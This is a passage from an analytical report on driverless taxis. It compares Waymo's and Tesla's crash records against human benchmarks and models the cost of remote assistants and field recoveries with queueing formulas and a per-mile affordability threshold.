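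Expansion also exposed faults. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that let them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. A software update was probably enough for low-speed contact with a gate. The school-bus violations are harder to excuse, because they continued after an update that was supposed to stop them. Under the stopping rule above, Waymo would have had to take its cars off school-bus routes at school times once the same dangerous fault recurred, until it could show it had fixed the problem.

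### Crash studies of Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's researchers have published two large studies comparing its driverless cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted the driverless crashes reported to NHTSA, divided by driverless miles, and compared the result with the rate for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first study, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), which covered 7.1 million miles. The second (2025) covered 56.7 million. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports its results for 25.3 million miles. The injury figure for the second Kusano study comes from Waymo's comment to Claims Journal in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers,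 IIHS Finds* (2026), and the serious-injury figure comes from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

| Work | Driverless miles | Less severe outcomes | Injuries | Serious injuries or deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes | 80% fewer | – |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims | 92% fewer claims | – |
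| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | – | 79% fewer | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Over 220 million | – | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | – | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | 81% fewer | – |

The larger totals include most of the miles in the smaller ones, so the six results are not independent confirmations. They do show that the injury reduction held steady as the fleet grew much larger. Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer airbag crashes in the March update, and the figure was the same in June.

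Human drivers crashing at Waymo's benchmark rate would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had about 183. For serious injuries or deaths, the numbers are about 58 and three. That count of three may rise, because Waymo classes a case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report by publication, but even ten more would leave the rate 78% below the benchmark.

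The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. One would expect this pattern if the car drives well but other drivers still run into it.

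The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% lower, instead of 82% lower, when compared with the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its count includes alleged injuries that may never have reached a police report, but it still favours the driverless cars.

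The death rate remains uncertain even after 271 million miles. Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on these cities' surface streets were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or about six times in 271 million miles. That is enough to detect a fleet several times as deadly as human drivers, but too few to measure a modest improvement.

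### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provide the most useful outside check, because they built their own benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two that had no usable description.

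Three researchers judged which of the remaining 736 crashes were police-reportable, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and company names. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the disputed cases. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash rate. Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes by this count, 64 of them without a driver.

Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million, compared with the human rate of 4.06. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The reduction was largest in Phoenix, at 76%, followed by Los Angeles at 71% and San Francisco at 35%. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human one, but that figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles.

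Some of the more detailed results are based on too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's cars were in three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the data are consistent with anything from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. There were no deaths, but a fleet as deadly as the human drivers would have had about one fatal crash on average over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of none.

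Part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. That would still be about two-thirds below the human rate on the same definition.

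The study has other limits. The researchers had to use judgement in reading crash descriptions, companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal. It doesn't cover freeways or anything after 2024, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other companies or to Waymo's future cities.

All of this evidence arrived after Waymo had removed its drivers. In 2020 the company had only tens of thousands of driverless miles, so it based its decision on supervised driving, replays and simulation. The later record suggests that those methods did not badly overestimate the cars' safety, which is a reason to give them some weight when Waymo enters the next city. That reason would be stronger if Waymo published the crash rate it had predicted for each release, so that outsiders could compare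 it with the actual rate.

### Tesla's monitored service

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Invited riders travelled with a monitor in the front passenger seat. Late that year Tesla began testing cars with nobody in the front seats, Electrek reported. On 22 January 2026 it removed the monitors from some cars in the service for the first time, though a supervising car still followed some of these.

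Journalists usually report that Tesla's cars crashed several times as often as human drivers during the period with monitors. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles. Electrek said this was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Both the mileage and the comparison are open to dispute.

The 800,000 miles are paid miles, but the federal reports also include crashes of cars with no passengers. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, they covered 1.2 million miles and crashed once every 86,000 miles. An earlier estimate was wrong for a different reason. In *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin, data points to gaps*, Jacobs divided the 250,000 miles driven since the June launch by the four crashes since September to get one crash per 62,500 miles. This left out the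 July crashes listed in the federal reports.

Estimates of the human crash rate also vary. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compared nine robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles with one police-reported human crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. The police-reported figure is a rate per crash, so the fairer comparison is Teoh and colleagues' per-vehicle figure for city streets, one every 246,000 miles.

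The largest uncertainty is how many of the 14 crashes a person would have reported. They include backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a contact with a heavy truck at 4 mph. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of crashes involving Level 4 cars in general were police-reportable. At that share, about three of the 14 would count, or one every 260,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. If all 14 count, Tesla's cars crashed more than four times as often as human drivers. Tesla's share is probably above 22%, because NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reports in June 2025, just before the service began. Tesla at first withheld the crash descriptions as confidential (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders couldn't sort the crashes as Teoh and colleagues had sorted Waymo's.

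The change in the reporting threshold also affects comparisons between the companies. Jacobs puts Waymo's rate at one reported crash every 98,600 miles, based on 1,267 crashes in about 125 million miles. Most of Waymo's reports date from the period when any contact counted, so this comparison probably makes Tesla look better than it should.

All 14 crashes happened with a monitor aboard who could stop the car, which matters more for the decision to remove the monitors. To estimate the crash rate without them, a reviewer has to add the crashes that monitors prevented, but Tesla had not published how often they intervened. An outsider therefore could not tell in January whether Tesla had met a reasonable safety threshold, and the crash record under supervision was no evidence that it had.

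Some crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. A company may leave such crashes out when it evaluates its software, but the service's crash record should include them, because driverless cars will still need help when they get stuck.

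### Tesla's cars without monitors

Tesla's expansion was slow until the summer. Understanding Robots puts the driverless fleet in Texas at around 25 cars in April. By the end of July, Tesla had registered 181 Model Ys for the service there, and the total later reached 578 vehicles, including 158 Cybercabs. A registered car may still run with a monitor, so only the Cybercabs give a reasonably firm minimum for the driverless fleet.

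The mileage rose even faster. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) says that Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors in late July and announced on 3 September that it had passed one million. *Robotaxi Tesla*, TecnoAndroid's Italian summary of the company's safety report, puts the total at 3.1 million by 18 October, eight times the July figure. Austin accounted for 2.1 million of those miles, Dallas for 608,000 and Houston for 226,000. Miami, Orlando and Tampa had about 160,000 between them, too few to draw many conclusions about any one of those cities.

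By the zero-event rule, a million miles without a given kind of crash is evidence only that the rate is below about one per 333,000 miles. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes in their first million miles, they could have been having them twice as often as human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' urban data. At one per 333,000 miles, the fleet would have had about six injury crashes in the roughly two million miles it drove over the next six weeks.

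Tesla does not seem to have had anywhere near six. It claims in its October report that there were no injuries or airbag deployments in the 3.1 million miles, over which it would have expected human drivers to have 9.1 injury crashes. A federal report appears to contradict the claim of no injuries. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla may not count unconfirmed injuries, or may not count hitting a pothole as a crash. Waymo's figures include alleged injuries, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable.

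The benchmark again affects how impressive one injury crash or none would be. At the human rate Tesla assumes, a fleet would be expected to have 9.1 injury crashes, and the chance of having at most one would be about 1 in 1,000. At Teoh and colleagues' lower rate for Austin, the expected number is 4.4, and the chance of at most one is about 7%. The injury record is therefore promising but not yet conclusive. These calculations also assume that Tesla's mileage figures are accurate.

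Counts of all crashes are less favourable. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data up to September, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 without. It puts the distance without monitors at nearly two million miles, or about one crash every 83,000. The newsletter's headline says that the robotaxis have become less safe, but its figures for the driverless cars point the other way:

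| Period in 2026 | Crashes without monitors | Approximate miles without monitors | Miles per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to July | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August and September | 15 | 1.6 million | 107,000 |

Crashes became more frequent because the cars drove much further. With so few events, part of the improvement may be luck, and late reports could still add to the September count. The routes, the software and the share of empty miles may all have changed too, so the improvement doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer.

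Most of these crashes were minor. Across the 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that discloses its use of AI. None happened on a highway. In July, Tesla's head of AI software said there had been no "notable" incident and that in the reported ones other road users had hit stationary cars, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That explanation doesn't fit a later crash in September, when a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. Motorhead also found three crashes since 22 January in which a remote operator was driving, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

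Dangerous driving may never appear in crash counts. On 9 October NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos. The agency listed no crashes or injuries and has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, Tesla should correct the fault now and keep the cars out of active school zones until it has.

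### Zoox and the Volkswagen–Mobileye programme

Zoox has removed the driver but kept its service limited. In Las Vegas, its cars run between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. In San Francisco, according to Understanding Robots, invited riders travel free, and anyone else has to start at a Zoox storefront and choose from about a dozen destinations. Zoox has about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles nationwide, while Waymo has around 4,000 cars.

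A small service on selected routes is a sensible early stage, but outsiders can't learn much from it unless the company publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged ten of Zoox's crashes from 2021 to 2024 to be police-reportable, but we can't tell whether that is a high rate without knowing the mileage. The team wants regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

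Volkswagen and Mobileye are working on a driverless version of the ID. Buzz van. In April 2025, Volkswagen and Uber announced that they planned to offer rides in it in Los Angeles from 2026. The test vans would still carry human operators. These tests can help estimate the critical rate, but they can't produce a crash record for driving without a human operator.

### What a company's willingness to expand proves

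Understanding Robots, whose author has a reputation as a Tesla sceptic, regards the growth of Tesla's driverless fleet as a credible signal that the company believes its technology is safe enough. This view has some merit, because Tesla can see its own intervention logs and has a lot to lose. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. Tesla also did not simply expand on schedule. It kept its monitors in place while it missed Musk's target of reaching half the US population by the end of 2025.

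A company can sincerely believe that its cars are safe and be wrong, and it may not find the mistake in its own logs. Expanding brings revenue and investors' confidence within weeks, while the rarest harms take tens of millions of miles to appear. A fleet with the average American rate of fatal crashes would have only about a 5% chance of one in 3.1 million miles. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have a 59% chance of driving that far without one.

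## Working out how many non-critical interventions a fleet can afford

Once its cars operate without drivers, the company still has to pay staff to help them. The cost depends on how often the cars need help, how long each request takes to handle, and how long a car may wait for a response. Keeping waits short is expensive because some staff have to sit idle, ready for the next request.

### From requests to a cost per mile

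A car that averages 12 mph in city traffic and needs help every 5 miles sends 2.4 requests an hour. If a remote assistant spends 30 seconds on each one, the car takes up 72 seconds of the assistant's time per hour, or 2%.

A hundred such cars send 240 requests an hour, and on average two are in progress at once. Two assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive at random. The assistants would be idle in some minutes and overloaded in others, and the queue would keep growing because they could never make up the idle time.

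Call centres solve this problem with Erlang C, a formula that grew out of work on telephone exchanges. It needs only the average number of requests in progress, *a*, and the number of assistants on duty, *c*:

**share of requests that wait = X ÷ (S + X)**

Here S = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!, which covers the moments when at least one assistant is free. X = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*) covers the moments when all of them are busy. With two requests in progress (*a* = 2) and five assistants (*c* = 5), S is 7 and X is 0.44, so about 6% of requests have to wait (0.44 ÷ 7.44). Those requests wait an average of 10 seconds, which is the length of a request divided by (*c* − *a*).

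If each assistant costs the company $30 an hour, five cost $150. The hundred cars cover 1,200 miles in that hour, so remote assistance costs 12.5 cents a mile. A driver in each car at the same rate would cost $2.50 a mile, 20 times as much.

| Assistants per 100 cars | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests | Cost per mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 44% | 30 seconds | 7.5 cents |
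| 4 | 17% | 15 seconds | 10 cents |
| 5 | 6% | 10 seconds | 12.5 cents |
| 6 | 2% | 7.5 seconds | 15 cents |

The formula assumes that any assistant can answer any car. Rudin and colleagues call this a queue-based model and contrast it with an assignment-based one, in which each assistant looks after particular cars. If each of the five assistants had her own 20 cars, 40% of requests would wait, for an average of 50 seconds, because one assistant could be overloaded while another had nothing to do. Assignment gives each car closer oversight, but Rudin and colleagues warn that staff become less vigilant when little is happening.

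### When requests double, take longer or arrive together

The next table changes one assumption at a time, then two together, and finally the size of the fleet.

| Case | Requests in progress | Waiting, with five assistants | Assistants needed for about 6% or less | Cost per mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 cars, as above | 2 | 6% | 5 | 12.5 cents |
| A request every 2.5 miles | 4 | 55% | 8 | 20 cents |
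| 60 seconds per request | 4 | 55% | 8 | 20 cents |
| Both changes | 8 | Queue keeps growing | 14 | 35 cents |
| 1,000 cars, otherwise as above | 20 | Queue keeps growing | 28 | 7 cents |

Doubling the work requires eight assistants instead of ten, because random peaks even out more in a bigger team. Eight are enough whether requests come twice as often or last twice as long, but longer requests lead to longer waits. With eight assistants, requests that have to wait are delayed by an average of 7.5 seconds in the second row and 15 seconds in the third.

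A company can also use this arithmetic to estimate the cost of having a second person check requests where a wrong answer could hurt someone. If those are one request in five, the work rises by 20%, and five assistants would leave 11% of requests waiting. A sixth assistant would bring that down to 4% and add 2.5 cents a mile, which is a small cost for catching some of the wrong answers.

Erlang C fails when requests have a common cause, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. If 30 of the 100 cars met the same closed road within a few seconds, the company would need 30 assistants on duty to answer them all at once, which would cost 75 cents a mile. Keeping other staff trained to help makes more sense. Rudin and colleagues describe hospital nurses who move between departments as demand changes, and suggest that fleet control rooms could likewise train floating staff.

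### What Cruise and Waymo disclosed

Cruise gave the most complete figures of any American company, though only after newspapers had reported on its remote staff. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. A spokesperson said a session typically occurred every four to five miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

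These figures are consistent. At 12 mph, four to five miles takes 20 to 25 minutes, and 2–4% of that is 24 to 60 seconds. Fifteen to 20 cars would keep an assistant busy for 30% to 80% of her shift. The worked case, with a request every five miles and one assistant per 20 cars, is therefore close to the lighter end of what Cruise reported.

Vogt said there was little cost benefit in reducing the help much further. At $30 an hour and 12 mph, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars costs 12.5 to 17 cents a mile, so eliminating requests for help would save at most that much. He was right when the saving is compared with the cost of a driver, but it is still noticeable for a service with thin margins. Cruise said its cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed one, so some of those requests were optional.

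Waymo gave staffing figures but no request rate. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one hour of an assistant's time for every 340 miles. At $30 an hour, assistance would cost 8.8 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. The true figure may be lower, because half of these assistants work abroad and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

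Waymo needs nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks to keep 70 on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Training adds to the cost, and Cruise gave its assistants two weeks of it before they started.

Waymo rides bring in about $15 to $17 each, according to City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*. At ten miles per ride, including empty miles between passengers, that is roughly $1.60 a mile. Remote assistance at $30 an hour would take about 5% or 6% of that revenue, while a driver at $2.50 a mile would cost more than the car earns.

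### What Chinese operators disclose

The number of remote staff in China has depended on regulation as well as on need. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allowed remote monitoring of driverless taxis, while most other automated vehicles had to carry a safety worker. According to the newsletter AV Market Strategist, as quoted by Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule. In the worked case, an operator with three cars would spend 6% of her time answering requests.

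The companies have since moved well beyond that. WeRide says in its 2025 results that it raised the number of cars per remote assistant in China from 10 in 2024 to 40. It credits an upgraded assistance system and software that resolves more unusual situations by itself. In Saudi Arabia it still had three cars per operator in March 2026, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report. Pony.ai had reached 20 cars per operator by early 2025 and was aiming for 30 by the end of that year, but it was still at 20, according to the Swedish report.

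Pony.ai has since become less specific. In the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said the ratio for ground and remote teams had "improved significantly" but gave no number. He also said three people per 100 robotaxis were enough for daily operations, but that figure may not include remote assistants, because his example was cars that find a charger and park without help.

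The table converts these ratios into a cost per mile at the same $30 an hour and 12 mph, assuming every car is moving. Chinese wages are lower, so the last column compares staffing levels, not actual spending.

| Fleet | Cars per remote worker | Cost per mile at US rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia, 2026 | 3 | 83 cents |
| WeRide, China, 2024 | 10 | 25 cents |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | 12.5–17 cents |
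| Pony.ai, 2025 | 20 | 12.5 cents |
| WeRide, China, 2025 | 40 | 6 cents |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 6 cents |

WeRide's move from 10 cars per assistant to 40 would save 19 cents a mile at these rates. Going to 80 would save only another 3 cents. WeRide also reported that its total cost of ownership in China fell by 38%, but cheaper vehicles account for part of that.

### Why a staffing ratio does not reveal the request rate

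The ratio of remote assistants to cars affects costs, but it is a weak measure of how often the cars need help because it doesn't show how busy the assistants are. AV Market Strategist nevertheless argues that having 70 agents for 3,000 cars proves Waymo's system handles the vast majority of situations without human help. Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, quoted by Longport, also treats the ratio as a key measure of a driverless service, now that counting interventions by a driver makes no sense.

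Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent includes parked cars. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, so if moving cars average 12 mph, about 2,000 of the 3,000 are on the road on average. That makes 28 moving cars per agent, which is why the cost based on mileage was 8.8 cents and the cost based on the ratio was only 6.

If all 70 agents answered requests without a break, Waymo's cars would get help about 3.5% of the time they were driving. They would therefore drive unaided at least 96% of the time, which supports the newsletter's main point. But Cruise reported 2–4% for its own cars, so Waymo's figure does not show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

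The number of requests could be almost anything below that limit. The table shows how far Waymo's cars would drive between requests at different workloads, with the same staff and mileage.

| Share of shift spent on requests | 15 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.8 miles | 3.5 miles | 14 miles |
| 40% | 3.5 miles | 7 miles | 28 miles |
| 10% | 14 miles | 28 miles | 113 miles |

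A company can also increase the number of cars per assistant without improving its cars. In the earlier example, growing the fleet from 100 cars to 1,000 raised the ratio from 20 cars per assistant to 36, although each car needed help just as often. Accepting longer waits also raises the ratio. With three assistants instead of five, the 100-car fleet would have 33 cars per assistant, and 44% of requests would have to wait.

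Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say* reports that seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey their request rates, calling them "confidential business information". Waymo did say that improvements had "materially reduced" requests, but an outsider can't calculate a cost from that without knowing the starting rate.

Rudin and colleagues say no single ratio of cars to operators suits every operation. They suggest a company could find its limit by giving each operator more cars until failures appear. For a service on public roads, that test should be run in a simulator or under supervision, because the failures would include late answers to cars stopped in traffic. Rudin and colleagues also want companies to set ratios for every role, not just for remote assistants.

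### The French cost model

The other roles can cost more than the remote staff. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports research that found robotaxi services spread the driver's work over several other jobs. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a French transport ministry working document, quantifies those jobs by comparing an automated service with the same service run by drivers.

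The model starts with how often a vehicle fails, meaning that it meets something it can't handle alone. Remote staff spend three minutes on each failure and resolve 95% of them. The other 5% also need a field worker for 30 minutes, including travel. A remote operator costs 1.25 times as much per hour as a driver, and a field worker 1.5 times as much. For an average failure, the remote work therefore costs as much as 3.75 minutes of a driver's time and the field work as much as 2.25 minutes, so field visits make up 37.5% of the labour cost.

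To size the remote team, the model first calculates the average number of calls in progress by multiplying the number of cars, the failures per car per hour and the length of each call. For ten cars that each fail once an hour, the average is half a call. The model then estimates the chance of any number of simultaneous calls with the Poisson distribution, a standard description of rare, independent events. It uses the smallest team that keeps overload within the downtime the operator will tolerate, and it sizes the field team the same way. French rules require at least two people in the remote team. The table gives DGITM's results for ten passenger cars.

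| Failures per car | Tolerated downtime | Remote staff | Field staff | Cost against drivers | Same, sharing field staff with other services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One an hour | 0.01% | 4 | 3 | +19% | −12% |
| One an hour | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | +9% | −22% |
| One an hour | 1% | 2 | 2 | −13% | −33% |
| One in 10 hours | 0.01% | 2 | 2 | −13% | −35% |
| One in 10 hours | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | −24% | −35% |
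| One in 100 hours | 0.01% | 2 | 1 | −24% | −35% |

With one failure an hour and a strict limit on downtime, automation costs more than drivers. Better reliability lowers staff costs, but the fleet soon reaches its minimum staff of two remote operators and one field worker. A company with ten cars saves nothing on staff by going from one failure in 100 hours to one in 1,000, but it could save a lot by sharing a field crew with a local bus operator.

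DGITM states that the service stops as soon as every remote operator is busy, but its staffing numbers fit a looser rule, under which the service stops only when there are more calls than operators. With two operators and one failure an hour, the looser rule gives about 1% downtime, as the table requires, while the stated rule would give about 8%. Anyone who used the table to staff a small fleet might therefore hire too few operators.

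In a simpler version of the model, savings depend on field staffing as well as the number of cars per remote operator. With ten cars per remote operator and ten per field worker, the automated service costs 37% less than one with drivers. With the same remote ratio but only two cars per field worker, it costs 12% more. DGITM calls its results exploratory, and the €50,000 assumed for each car's automated system is the ministry's own estimate, while an industry group supplied the other costs. The comparison between staffing levels should be more reliable than the percentages.

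### Crews, tow trucks and lost rides

Applied directly to the worked case, DGITM's 5% would mean a field visit every 100 miles. That is probably far too many, since a 30-second question is usually a smaller problem than the three-minute failures in the French model. The cost of each visit is easier to estimate:

- Half an hour of a field worker's time at $45 an hour is $22.50.
- If one recovery in five needs a tow truck at $200, towing adds an average of $40.
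- A car that is out of service for an hour loses about $19, at 12 mph and $1.60 a mile.
- A refund for the interrupted ride costs about $16.

Each recovery costs close to $100 in total. The towing figures are assumptions, and a car stuck in a busy junction could cost far more, for instance by blocking others from the same fleet. At $100 each, recoveries cost 1 cent a mile if they happen every 10,000 miles and 10 cents a mile if they happen every 1,000 miles. One every 100 miles would cost $1 a mile, eight times the cost of the remote assistants.

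Many cars can need recovery at once, too. On 1 April 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan with passengers trapped inside, according to CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD*. If each of 100 cars needed a half-hour visit, ten field workers would take five hours to visit them all.

A request may lose the company some driving time even when an assistant answers promptly. A car that stands still for 30 seconds misses a tenth of a mile, which is worth about 16 cents if the car would otherwise have been earning fares. At one request every five miles, the loss is about 3 cents a mile. It is smaller if the car asks early and keeps moving while it waits, as Cruise's cars apparently often did.

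Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for control rooms, including how long stopped vehicles wait for a response, how often a vehicle needs recovery and how much time the fleet spends out of service. An investor would learn more about the cost of help from those three than from the number of cars per assistant.

Costs unrelated to interventions also reduce what the company can spend on them. DGITM allows an hour of depot work per vehicle per day for cleaning sensors and checking equipment. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day, so at $30 an hour that hour would cost 16 cents a mile, nearly twice as much as Waymo's remote assistance at the same hourly rate. Lou's self-parking cars are an attempt to cut this labour. TMTPost's *小马智行三季报*, a report on Pony.ai's third quarter of 2026, lists maintenance, insurance and charging among the costs that remain without a safety driver. It also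 says that Pony.ai's insurance cost per car fell by 19% on renewal.

### Larger models in the cloud as helpers

Mobileye has proposed using larger AI models in the cloud to do work that remote staff do now. These models can be too big to run in the car and may take several seconds to respond, so they suit only requests that can wait.

The saving depends on which requests are left for people. Suppose a model resolves 80% of requests in the worked case. If the rest take the usual 30 seconds each, two assistants can handle 100 cars with about 7% of requests waiting, and the labour cost falls from 12.5 cents a mile to 5. But the model would probably resolve the easy requests, leaving those that take longer. If these take 90 seconds each, the company needs four assistants to keep the share of requests that wait below 6%, and the cost falls only to 10 cents.

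With one request every five miles, those savings are worth 37.5 cents and 12.5 cents per request. The model has to cost less than that per request, or people would be cheaper. A cloud model also can't physically move a stranded car out of a junction, so any savings are small compared with the cost of frequent recoveries.

A stronger argument for cloud models is that they could answer many cars at once. If 30 cars reached the same closed road together, 30 copies of the model could look at it, as long as the data link still worked and the company had reserved the computing power. But the copies would share the same weaknesses. If the model misread the road layout, it could give all 30 cars the same wrong answer, whereas five people might not all make the same mistake. An operator should therefore test the model on past requests, particularly those where a wrong answer is dangerous, and measure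 how often it answers wrongly instead of passing the request to a person.

### A formula for the economic threshold

The company first works out its margin before help, which is revenue per mile minus everything except interventions. That includes the vehicle, energy, depot work, insurance and the profit it requires. Crashes need separate treatment, because the safety threshold governs them. The economic threshold is then:

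**highest affordable requests per mile = margin before help ÷ (w × t ÷ u + d + f × F)**

- *w* is the hourly cost of an assistant, and *t* is the time she spends on a request, in hours.
- *u* is the share of paid time that assistants spend on requests, which comes from the queueing formula.
- *d* is the cost of the delay to the car.
- *f* is the share of requests that end in a field recovery, and *F* is the cost of a recovery.

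In the worked case, *w* is $30, *t* is 1/120 of an hour and *u* is 0.4, because two of the five assistants are busy on average. Each request therefore costs 62.5 cents in remote labour. Delay adds 16 cents. If one request in 1,000 needs a $100 recovery, that adds another 10 cents, for a total of 88.5 cents. With a margin of 30 cents a mile, the fleet can afford one request every 3 miles.

The next table gives the fewest miles between requests that the fleet can afford. The margins are illustrative because robotaxi companies don't publish theirs in this form.

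| Margin before help | One recovery per 1,000 requests | One per 100 | One per 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents a mile | 8.9 miles | 18 miles | 58 miles |
| 30 cents a mile | 3.0 miles | 6.0 miles | 19 miles |
| 60 cents a mile | 1.5 miles | 3.0 miles | 9.6 miles |

A fleet that asks for help every 5 miles and has a margin of 30 cents can pay for that help if one request in 1,000 ends in a recovery, but not if one in 100 does. To cut costs, managers should therefore first try to reduce how often cars get stuck. Answering each request a few seconds faster saves less and may make the answers worse.

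The company has to recalculate *u* whenever the request rate or fleet size changes. For example, at one request every 3 miles, seven assistants could handle 100 cars and would be busy nearly half the time, so each request would cost a little less than the formula first gave.

Local prices can change the threshold substantially. Pony.ai reported 23 to 25 orders and 338 to 394 yuan (about $50 to $58) of net revenue per car per day in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. A remote post staffed around the clock at $30 an hour costs $720 a day. Split across 20 cars, that is $36 per car, which would take about two-thirds of the revenue. At Chinese fares, a company needs cheaper staff, more cars per assistant or both.

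A company can cover the cost of each mile and still lose money overall. City News Service reports that WeRide spent 1.4 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, about twice its total revenue. The margin in the formula can include a share of that spending, but the share per mile depends on how many miles the fleet will eventually drive. A company that expects rapid growth will assign less of this spending to each mile and conclude that it can afford more requests.

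## Why the safety threshold comes before the economic one

The service is profitable if help is cheap enough, so a company can calculate the economic threshold without checking whether its cars would brake for a man carrying a mattress. The usual view is that the driver should stay until critical incidents are rare enough, even if the service would be profitable without her.

The safety threshold comes first only in the decision to remove the driver. Engineers can work on safety and economics at the same time, and a safe service that loses money can continue for as long as its owners will fund it.

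### The argument for the order

In a critical incident, a crash is seconds away, and a remote worker needs about ten seconds just to take in the scene. Hiring more remote staff therefore can't make up for dangerous software, although it can make up for cars that request help too often.

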